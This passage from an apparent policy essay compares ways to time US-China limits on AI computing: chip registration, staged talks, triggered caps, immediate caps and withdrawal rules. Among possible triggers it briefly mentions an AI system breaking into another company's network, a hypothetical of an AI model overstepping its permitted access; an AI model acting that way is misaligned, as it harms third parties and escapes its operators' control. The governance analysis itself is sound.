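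Registration is also urgent because every unregistered chip is one more to find later. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project using chips diverted before a deal would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had at the time. If training methods improved threefold a year, then after about three years such a project could match what those labs had been able to do. Plan A would slow research into training methods to prevent this. Starting the registry earlier would also leave fewer chips to divert.

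Caps are the hardest to time. Imposing them early protects against dangerous models and puts less equipment at stake, but rules written now could target the wrong thing. Caps also need checks that work, and some of the tools that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses, such as cryptographic proof that a training run complied with the rules, are not ready.

### Stages, triggers or an immediate cap

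Scher and colleagues want a very strict agreement but propose building up to it in stages, beginning with openness and measures to build trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with even less. They want American and Chinese experts to compare methods of testing and controlling AI, without trading concessions. The two countries might agree on "red lines" once there was enough trust. Their example is the 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, without either country making its own restraint depend on the other's.

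Even limited talks can fail. When the United States and China met in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade disputes. R Street worries instead that negotiating in stages might succeed, because friendly talks could gradually lead to binding limits that it thinks the United States should never accept.

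Stages also take time, so if the final stage is a capacity cap that arrives after three years, there could be 18 times as much computing to limit. A staged approach would look better if capacity growth slowed, if early inspections built trust, or if tests suggested that dangerous abilities were still far away. Governments could make the delay less harmful by fixing the baseline date at the first stage.

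A triggered limit would let governments sign now and impose the cap only after an agreed event. The event could be total computing capacity reaching a certain level, a test result, or an accident such as an AI system breaking into another company's network. Finke proposes four criteria for deciding when to relax a limit, which are just as useful for deciding when to tighten one. The condition should reflect the real danger, be easy to verify, leave states enough control over their own decisions, and have worked in earlier treaties.

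A trigger for the cap should be easy to verify and closely tied to danger, but these requirements often conflict. Inspectors could check whether a country had passed a million H100-equivalents of computing power, but that number might have little to do with danger. A test of whether AI can automate its own development would be more relevant, but companies would have a reason to hide or dispute the result. A trigger makes sense only if researchers can find a warning sign that reliably appears early enough to impose the cap before the danger arrives. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this yet.

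Sunk investment can also undermine an early agreement. A government might sincerely agree to close its data centres if a certain event occurs, then change its mind once they are built. In the original example, closing a finished site loses 11 to gain 5, so the government would keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 6. A promise with no penalty would do little to discourage construction, because investors would expect the government to break it.

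An immediate cap avoids that problem because it applies before more sites are built. It would be the best choice if tests showed that the next generation of models could cause a catastrophe and trial inspections showed that governments could detect violations. Without good inspections, a country that obeyed the cap might fall behind others that secretly broke it. If the danger turned out to be small, the world would have given up useful AI unnecessarily. States could limit that loss by starting with a high cap, provided they could agree on how to lower it.

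All three designs also need rules for ending the limits. None of the treaties Finke surveyed listed specific conditions for declaring its goal complete and ending the treaty. Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would decide what must be true before development can safely resume. But if companies expect the limits to expire, they may stockpile chips and prepare large training runs. The agreement might then have to restrict those preparations too.

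Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about four months. This would give members time to leave and respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Scher and colleagues' draft would require twelve months' notice and make the departing country disable its larger clusters before leaving. A country that left after four months with all its chips could immediately start a training run that the agreement had forbidden.
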